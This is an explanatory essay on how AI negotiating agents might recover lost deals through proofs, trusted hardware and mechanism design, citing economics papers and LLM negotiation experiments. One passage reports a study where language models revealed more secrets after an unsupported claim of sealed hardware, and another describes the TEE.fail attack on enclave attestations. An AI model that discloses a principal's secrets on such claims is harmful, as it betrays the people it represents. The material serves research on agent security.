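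A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If a rival supplier has signed a quote, a buyer could prove that the quote is below 0.45 without showing the exact figure. A buyer with trustworthy evidence of its valuation could prove only that it lies between 0.55 and 0.7, which is the kind of partial disclosure that Glode and colleagues recommend. In principle, a country could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. In each case, the other side has to trust whoever produced the underlying evidence.

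In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out that proving selected facts can also mislead. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift might see proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and learn only after paying that the product is an elephant. Even proof that an invention is possible can be valuable to a competitor.

Stephenson and colleagues' alternative is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 with a buyer's investment but only 0.4 if the inventor develops it alone. If the inventor explains it first, the buyer can take the idea without paying, so the inventor keeps quiet. Inside the environment, the inventor's agent can show everything to the buyer's agent. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and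 the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the session. In their model, the agents settle on a price of 0.6, and each side gains 0.2.

This works because the buyer's agent can examine the invention. If the principals had typed in their valuations for an ordinary item, the hardware would keep those numbers secret but couldn't verify them. Still, *Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests that agents could share valuations more freely, and with less risk, if the other side was sure to forget them after a failed negotiation. But the other side could still use the number during the negotiation, so a buyer at 0.6 would also need a commitment on price.

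Stephenson and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes and suggest limiting the buyer's agent to a fixed budget. In one example, the budget raises the largest payment error the buyer can tolerate from 0.4 to 0.6. They also calculate how valuable a secret can be before the hardware's operators would profit from stealing it, and propose dividing secrets among several operators.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard. According to SecurityWeek, this requires physical access to the machine but can expose the keys that sign attestations, the certificates showing which program ran. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. Whoever hosts the machine could therefore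 read the other side's secrets or forge a certificate, so two bargaining agents would be safer on hardware that neither principal controls.

The agents also have to recognise when they are safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer a buyer's questions about an invention and scored how much they revealed from 0 to 1. The prompts varied what the models were told about sealed hardware, though none of the models ran in it.

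| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No sealed environment | 0.30 |
| An unsupported claim that the environment was sealed | 0.45 |
| The claim, with a successful attestation | 0.47 |
| The claim, with a failed attestation | 0.09 |

A failed attestation made all ten models more guarded, but a successful one added little on average to the bare claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more after a successful check, while GPT-4o revealed much less. The models were thus willing to trust an unverified claim, and some distrusted valid evidence for it. A principal could have ordinary software check the certificate and give the model the secret only if the certificate is valid. This would at least prevent the model from revealing the secret in response to a false claim.

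## Which trading rules and mediators recover lost deals?

Most bargaining agents will be unable to prove what an item is worth to their principals, but they may still recover some lost deals by bargaining under different rules. Most known remedies drop one of the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem, such as the ban on outside money or the assumption that there is only one buyer and one seller.

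### Paying for every deal

A sponsor can restore full efficiency by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported valuation. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) calls this rule the VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) mechanism.

With both valuations uniform from 0 to 1, the sponsor pays out 1/6 per pair on average. The double auction already realises an average surplus of 9/64 per pair without a sponsor, so the subsidy adds only about 0.026. The sponsor spends $6.40 for every extra dollar of surplus, although the money goes to the parties and isn't wasted.

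Two agents could also collude to take the sponsor's money. If the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 0, the buyer gets the item for nothing and the sponsor pays the seller 1, whatever the item is worth.

### One price for everyone

A fixed price requires no outside subsidy and gives neither party a reason to misreport its valuation. In the uniform case, a price of 0.5 realises 75% of the maximum surplus, the same share as the 0.5 convention in the double auction.

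Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that fixed prices are essentially the only rules that give both parties a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other party does. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) explains that the buyer would understate its valuation if doing so lowered the price, and the seller would overstate its valuation if doing so raised the price. Since the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, the price can't depend on the valuation either party reports.

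A party with a dominant strategy doesn't need a prior. At a fixed price, a buyer only has to know its own valuation, whereas in the double auction it also has to know how sellers' costs are distributed and how much sellers will exaggerate them. This makes fixed prices useful when two developers have trained their agents to expect different things. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, reaches a similar conclusion about traders who reason only a few steps about each other's strategies instead of playing an equilibrium. If nobody can observe how many steps each trader takes, only fixed prices, possibly drawn at random, give them a reason to be honest.

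Whoever sets the price still has to know something about the parties. McAfee proves that the share of the maximum surplus secured by a price p is at least the smaller of two probabilities, the probability that the seller's cost c is below p and the probability that the buyer's valuation v is above p. The proof splits the surplus from a deal, which is the interval from c to v, at the price. The rule loses the part above p only when c is also above p, and the part below p only when v is also below p. If the buyer's median valuation exceeds the seller's median cost, any price between the two medians therefore secures at least half of the surplus. The actual share can be higher than the guarantee. In the uniform case, a price of 0.5 secures 75% of the surplus, while the guarantee is 50%.

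When the medians are reversed, the guarantee can become very weak. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best fixed price always secures at least 73.8% of the maximum welfare, and that no higher figure holds in general. Welfare includes what the item was already worth to the seller, which makes any rule look better than it does when measured by surplus. In the uniform case, welfare averages 1/2 without trade, 5/8 with a price of 0.5 and 2/3 with full efficiency, so the fixed price secures 94% of the maximum welfare but 75% of the maximum surplus.

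For surplus alone, the guarantee depends on how large the possible gains are compared with what the seller already has. If the two are equal, Lin and colleagues find that the best price secures at least 54% of the surplus. If the gains are a hundredth as large, the figure is 26%, and it falls towards zero as the gains shrink further. The hardest cases involve a buyer whose valuation is nearly always ordinary but very occasionally enormous. A price high enough for sellers with high costs is then too high for the buyer in the ordinary case.

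Allowing cheap and expensive deals at different prices might help a truthful rule recover more trades, but it can require a subsidy. Suppose the rule lets a seller at 0.1 trade with a buyer at 0.3, and a seller at 0.7 trade with a buyer at 0.9. If the seller at 0.1 meets the buyer at 0.9, the buyer could claim 0.3 and the seller could claim 0.7. To keep both truthful, the rule must charge the buyer at most 0.3 and pay the seller at least 0.7, which leaves a shortfall of at least 0.4.

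Trading by lottery can remove this deficit if the rule may sometimes charge the buyer more than it pays the seller. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a rule of this kind that beats every fixed price. Babaioff and colleagues show that the improvement can be arbitrarily large for both parties, even when the rule destroys the extra money. But they prove that no such rule guarantees any constant share of the maximum surplus, so the added complexity helps only for some distributions.

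### Sharing the ownership

Part of the difficulty is that each party knows whether it will buy or sell. A seller always gains from a higher price, so it exaggerates its valuation. Two partners who each own half of an asset don't know in advance which of them will buy the other out. A partner that overstates its valuation may sell its half for more, or may have to buy the other half at too high a price.

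Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, proved that partners can always transfer the whole asset to whoever values it most, as long as no partner owns too large a share. With two partners whose valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the limit is about 79%. Up to that limit, the average surplus of 1/6 covers the partners' information rents.

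| Larger partner's share | Rents needed | Is full efficiency possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (an ordinary sale) | 0.333 | No |
| 90% | 0.243 | No |
| 75% | 0.146 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.083 | Yes |

Two equal partners can use a simple auction in which each bids a price for the whole asset, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at half the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, a partner with valuation x bids 1/6 + 2x/3. Partners with valuations of 0.4 and 0.6 bid about 0.433 and 0.567, so the second buys the first's half for 0.25. Both misstate their valuations, but because they use the same formula, the partner with the higher valuation still bids more. In an ordinary double auction, the seller's formula adds a larger constant than the buyer's, so a seller with a valuation of 0.4 asks for more than a buyer with a valuation of 0.6 bids, and they don't trade.

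Ownership has to be shared before the bargaining starts, because a seller that first offered a buyer half the asset would have to bargain over the price of that half with the same hidden valuations. Loertscher and Marx add that when the two partners' ranges of valuations overlap, shared ownership allows full efficiency only if the partners also have equal bargaining power. The remedy therefore suits an asset that two firms buy together, such as a dataset, if they agree on the auction when they buy it.

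### Two assets at once

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties who have two different assets between them. Each party has a hidden value for each asset alone and for both together. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
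|---|---|---|
| Complements | Full efficiency impossible | Possible for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions | Full efficiency impossible |

Suppose two firms each own a patent that is worth at most 0.1 alone, while both patents together are worth between 0.5 and 1 to either firm. Each firm would lose little by selling its patent and could gain a lot by buying the other. The surplus is enough to cover the information rents, so the firms can always agree on who should hold both patents. If one firm owned both from the start, the firms would face Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem again, with the pair as the single item.

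The result for substitutes with one owner is more fragile, since it relies on cases where holding both assets can be worse than holding one, perhaps because each licence comes with compliance costs. An owner that could discard an unwanted asset for free would be less willing to trade. For agents, negotiating two items together can therefore help or make no difference, depending on who owns them.

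### More buyers and sellers

In a market with many traders, each one has less influence on the price and so less reason to misreport its valuation. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) studies a double auction with m buyers and m sellers in which a single price balances supply and demand. In every equilibrium, misreporting shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency shrinks at least as fast as 1/m². With ten times as many traders, the upper bound on the inefficiency is one hundredth as large.

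McAfee's 1992 rule also makes honesty a dominant strategy. It ranks the traders and takes the price from the first pair that shouldn't trade. Suppose the buyers' valuations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the sellers' costs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Two trades are worthwhile, and the remaining pair's valuation and cost average 0.5, which becomes the price. Both worthwhile pairs accept it, so the market is fully efficient, and no one who trades has affected the price they pay or receive.

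If the last buyer's valuation were 0 instead of 0.3, the average would be 0.35, which the seller at 0.4 would refuse. The rule then cancels the least valuable trade and uses that pair's valuations to set the prices. The buyer at 0.9 pays 0.6, the seller at 0.1 receives 0.4, and the market operator keeps the difference. The pair at 0.4 and 0.6 again fails to trade, but this time only a fifth of the market's surplus is lost.

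These results assume that everyone is trading the same good. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, consider markets where each buyer can trade only with certain sellers. The best self-financing mechanism still secures at least half of the maximum surplus. That is the same guarantee as for a single pair, so competition between possible trades doesn't necessarily improve the worst case. A platform that gathers hundreds of agents will help most when their goods are interchangeable.

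### Betting on the other side's report

The theorem also requires the two valuations to be independent. If they are correlated, each party's valuation is evidence about the other's, and a mechanism can use this to detect lies.

Suppose the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost tend to be high in the same months. A buyer with a low valuation thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller's cost is low, while a buyer with a high valuation thinks there is a 20% chance. The mechanism makes any buyer that claims a low valuation accept a bet, which wins 0.1 if the seller reports a low cost and loses 0.4 otherwise. On average, an honest low-value buyer breaks even and a high-value buyer that lied would lose 0.3, so the mechanism no longer has to pay the high-value buyer to be honest.

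McAfee credits this idea to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean for a limited number of types, and to his own 1992 paper with Philip Reny for continuous types. McAfee and Reny also found a rule that allows efficient trade in more cases by making the buyer's payment depend on the seller's information.

The bets become impractically large when the correlation is weak. If the chances were 51% and 49% instead of 80% and 20%, the buyer would have to risk losing 7.65 for a chance to win 7.35 to face the same penalty for lying, even though the item is worth at most 1. The parties also have to agree on the odds, because agents with different priors could easily see a fair bet as very unfavorable and refuse to take part.

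### A quota on claims

Two firms that trade often can link their deals. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed this approach in 2007. It relies on averages becoming predictable over many independent decisions. Figueroa and Skreta contrast their own result with this approach.

Suppose a buyer values each item at $100 or $10, and the seller's cost is $0 or $90, with all combinations equally likely. Trade creates a surplus unless the buyer's valuation is $10 and the seller's cost is $90. The buyer reports a valuation and the seller reports a cost to a program, which executes the trade at the midpoint whenever the reported valuation exceeds the reported cost. In a single deal with an honest seller, a buyer with a valuation of $100 gains an average of $27.50 by reporting it honestly and $47.50 by claiming $10.

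Now suppose the firms trade 20 items, and the buyer must claim $100 for exactly ten of them and $10 for the rest. To understate one valuation, it has to overstate another. Understating gains the buyer $20 on average, but claiming $100 for an item worth $10 turns an average gain of $2.50 into an average loss of $62.50. The buyer therefore does better to be honest wherever the quota allows. A similar quota gives the seller a similar incentive.

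The quota itself forces some false claims, because a buyer that happens to have twelve high-value items must understate two. With 20 deals, forced false claims on both sides reduce the surplus by about 13%, while the best rule for one deal at a time would lose 6% here. The loss under the quota falls to about 4% with 200 deals and about 1.3% with 2,000.

Linking suits software agents because two purchasing programs might make 2,000 small deals in a month, and a short script can count their claims. The quotas on those claims still have to match how often each valuation really occurs, and a firm could get around its quota by opening a second account.

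### What a go-between can do

A neutral mediator is an obvious choice to run such a quota. It could also help with single deals by hearing both valuations in confidence and announcing only whether to trade and at what price. The parties would save the time spent on offers and wouldn't have to guess which equilibrium the other was playing, and a failed negotiation would reveal little about either side's limit.

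But the mediator plays the same role as the trusted coordinator in the theorem's proof, so in the uniform case it can't realise more than 84.4% of the surplus on average. Even to reach that figure with honest reports, it has to reject some deals that it can tell could benefit both sides, including the one between the pair at 0.4 and 0.6.

The mediator has to refuse the deal at 0.5. If the agents knew that it traded at the midpoint of any two reports with a surplus, they would shade their reports as they would bids in a double auction, and the deal would fail anyway. A few lines of ordinary code would refuse every time, but a language model trained to be helpful might make exceptions, so it may be a poor choice for this job.

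Hearing a report is therefore very different from knowing the truth, which Erdogan and colleagues had simply given to the mediator in their experiment.

A mediator also has to be neutral. In Loertscher and Marx's model, an intermediary runs the bargaining and can put more weight on one side's gains. If it counts only the seller's gains, the buyer faces the take-it-or-leave-it offer that is best for the seller, and the share of surplus realised drops to 75%. A buyer would have reason to worry about a mediator built by the seller's software supplier.

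### Mediating the choice of agent

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that mediators should step in earlier, when principals design their agents. In their main example, two principals choose between an expensive model and a cheap one for a contract negotiation. The second principal can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts power to that principal.

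| Outcome | First principal | Second principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Equilibrium if a platform bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both principals would prefer the second row to the first, but each gains by switching to a cheap model. Banning the tool produces the highest total of the three but leaves the second principal slightly worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge this objection and suggest that designers could require a mediator to leave nobody worse off. They also concede that some markets correct themselves and that a badly chosen restriction could do more harm than good.

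A mediator can sometimes change behavior by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two principals must choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, the first principal gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats don't match, each loses 2. The mediator promises to pay the first principal 6 if it chooses language and the other doesn't. Language is then the first principal's best choice whatever the other does, so the second principal chooses it too, and the mediator pays nothing. The mediator could also toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, which would give each principal 4 on average.

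The mediator in these examples knows every payoff, so the examples don't directly address hidden valuations. A platform could still limit the damage from fixed agents by banning them, which would require it to recognise a fixed agent but not to know anyone's valuation. When two firms in the uniform case chose independently between fixed and flexible agents, they realised 76% of the surplus and gained 0.063 each. Admitting only flexible agents would raise those figures to 84.4% and 0.070.

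### Do the guarantees survive language models?

A language model may not be honest even when honesty is provably its best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested this with two small Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, in 30 trials per condition.

In the auction task, three agents submitted sealed bids. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so honest bidding was a dominant strategy. With valuations such as 40, 65 and 90, the agent that values the item at 90 should win and pay 65. With both models, the right bidder won every time. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1's was exactly 90 in only one and ranged from 75 to 100.

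Llama 3.1's errors did no harm because the next valuation was so much lower that any bid above 65 would have won if the others bid honestly. An agent that bid 100 would have lost 5 against a rival that bid 95, and an agent that bid 75 would have missed a profitable purchase against a rival that bid 80. The perfect efficiency score is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do in a closer contest.

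In the second task, agents negotiated over two divisible issues that they valued differently. The best deal gave each agent all of the issue it cared about more. Splitting both issues evenly achieved 75% of the best deal's total value. The agents either talked freely, exchanged structured messages, or exchanged structured messages that a separate program checked for rule violations.

| Model and condition | Deals reached | Efficiency of completed deals |
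|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, free talk | 90% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1, structured | 100% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1, structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, free talk | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% |

Part of the improvement in the deal rate comes from a measurement error. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations between Llama 3.1 agents and found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed. Counting these raises the 90% deal rate to about 97%. Checking the messages made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average, and most deals remained closer to an even split than to the best deal. A checker can reject an offer that breaks the rules, but it can't detect that both agents have overlooked a better trade.

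In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they reached agreement in only one of 24 trials. This result shows little about the mechanism, because a coding error gave every condition the same instructions and the computing quota ran out before the experiment was finished.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether presenting the rules more clearly helps. It used four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3, that could understand an auction but still made mistakes. In a sealed auction with valuations between $0 and $49, Gemma bid an average of $5.30 too little and GPT-4o an average of $3.30 too little.

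They then ran the same auction with a rising price and asked each agent at every step whether to stay in. The average error fell to $0.30 for Gemma and $0.50 for GPT-4o. With a rising price, an agent only has to notice that the current price is still below its valuation, whereas in a sealed auction it has to work out why a lower bid wouldn't get it a lower price. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if, whenever an agent could depart from the best strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

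A fixed price also passes this test, because the worst outcome of accepting a profitable price is no deal, which is also the best outcome of refusing it.

Explanations helped when they showed why honesty was safe. In a separate task where agents ranked schools, one such explanation reduced errors from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts to plan ahead or think about opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models are already close to truthful in these tasks, so the interface probably matters most for principals who use cheap models.

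### Who would refuse an efficient rule?

Even a rule that works as intended needs both parties' consent, and whether they give it depends on when they have to decide. Suppose each party pays an entry fee of 1/12 to fund the VCG subsidy. The two fees total 1/6, which covers the average subsidy. If the parties decide before learning their valuations, each expects a net gain of 0.083, compared with 0.070 from the double auction, so both should agree.

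Some buyers and sellers will refuse to join once they know their valuations. A buyer with valuation v expects to gain v²/2 before the fee, so any buyer with a valuation below 0.41 expects to lose by joining, as does any seller with a valuation above 0.59. Figueroa and Skreta use "critical type" for the type least willing to join an efficient rule. Here the critical types are a buyer at 0 and a seller at 1, who would pay the fee and never trade.

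Such parties rarely have a worthwhile deal to make, but their fees help pay for everyone else's deals. If they stayed away and only the willing types took part, the subsidy would average 0.41 per pair while the fees would still bring in 0.17, and the fund would soon be bankrupt. The pair at 0.4 and 0.6 would both want to join, each expecting a net gain of 0.097.

A party with bargaining power has a further reason to object. A seller that can name its own price never does better with a fixed price of 0.5. At a cost of 0.4, for example, its expected profit is 0.09 with its own price and 0.05 with the fixed one. Every buyer with a valuation above 0.5 but below 1 prefers the fixed price. Both rules realise 75% of the surplus, so a dispute over which to use is only about how to divide it.

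The parties could settle that dispute with the self-funded rule if they considered it early enough. Before learning its cost, a seller that can name its price expects to gain 0.083, the same as under the self-funded rule. The rule would double the buyer's expected gain from 0.042 to 0.083. With a slightly lower fee for the seller and a slightly higher one for the buyer, both would be better off than when the seller names its price.

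AI agents make early agreement more practical because a principal can accept a platform's terms once, before giving its agent anything to buy or sell. The terms would have to cover every deal of a certain kind for a fixed period, and principals would have to pay the fees in advance. If principals could join only for the purchases they cared about most, those with low valuations would not join, and the fund would run out just as before.
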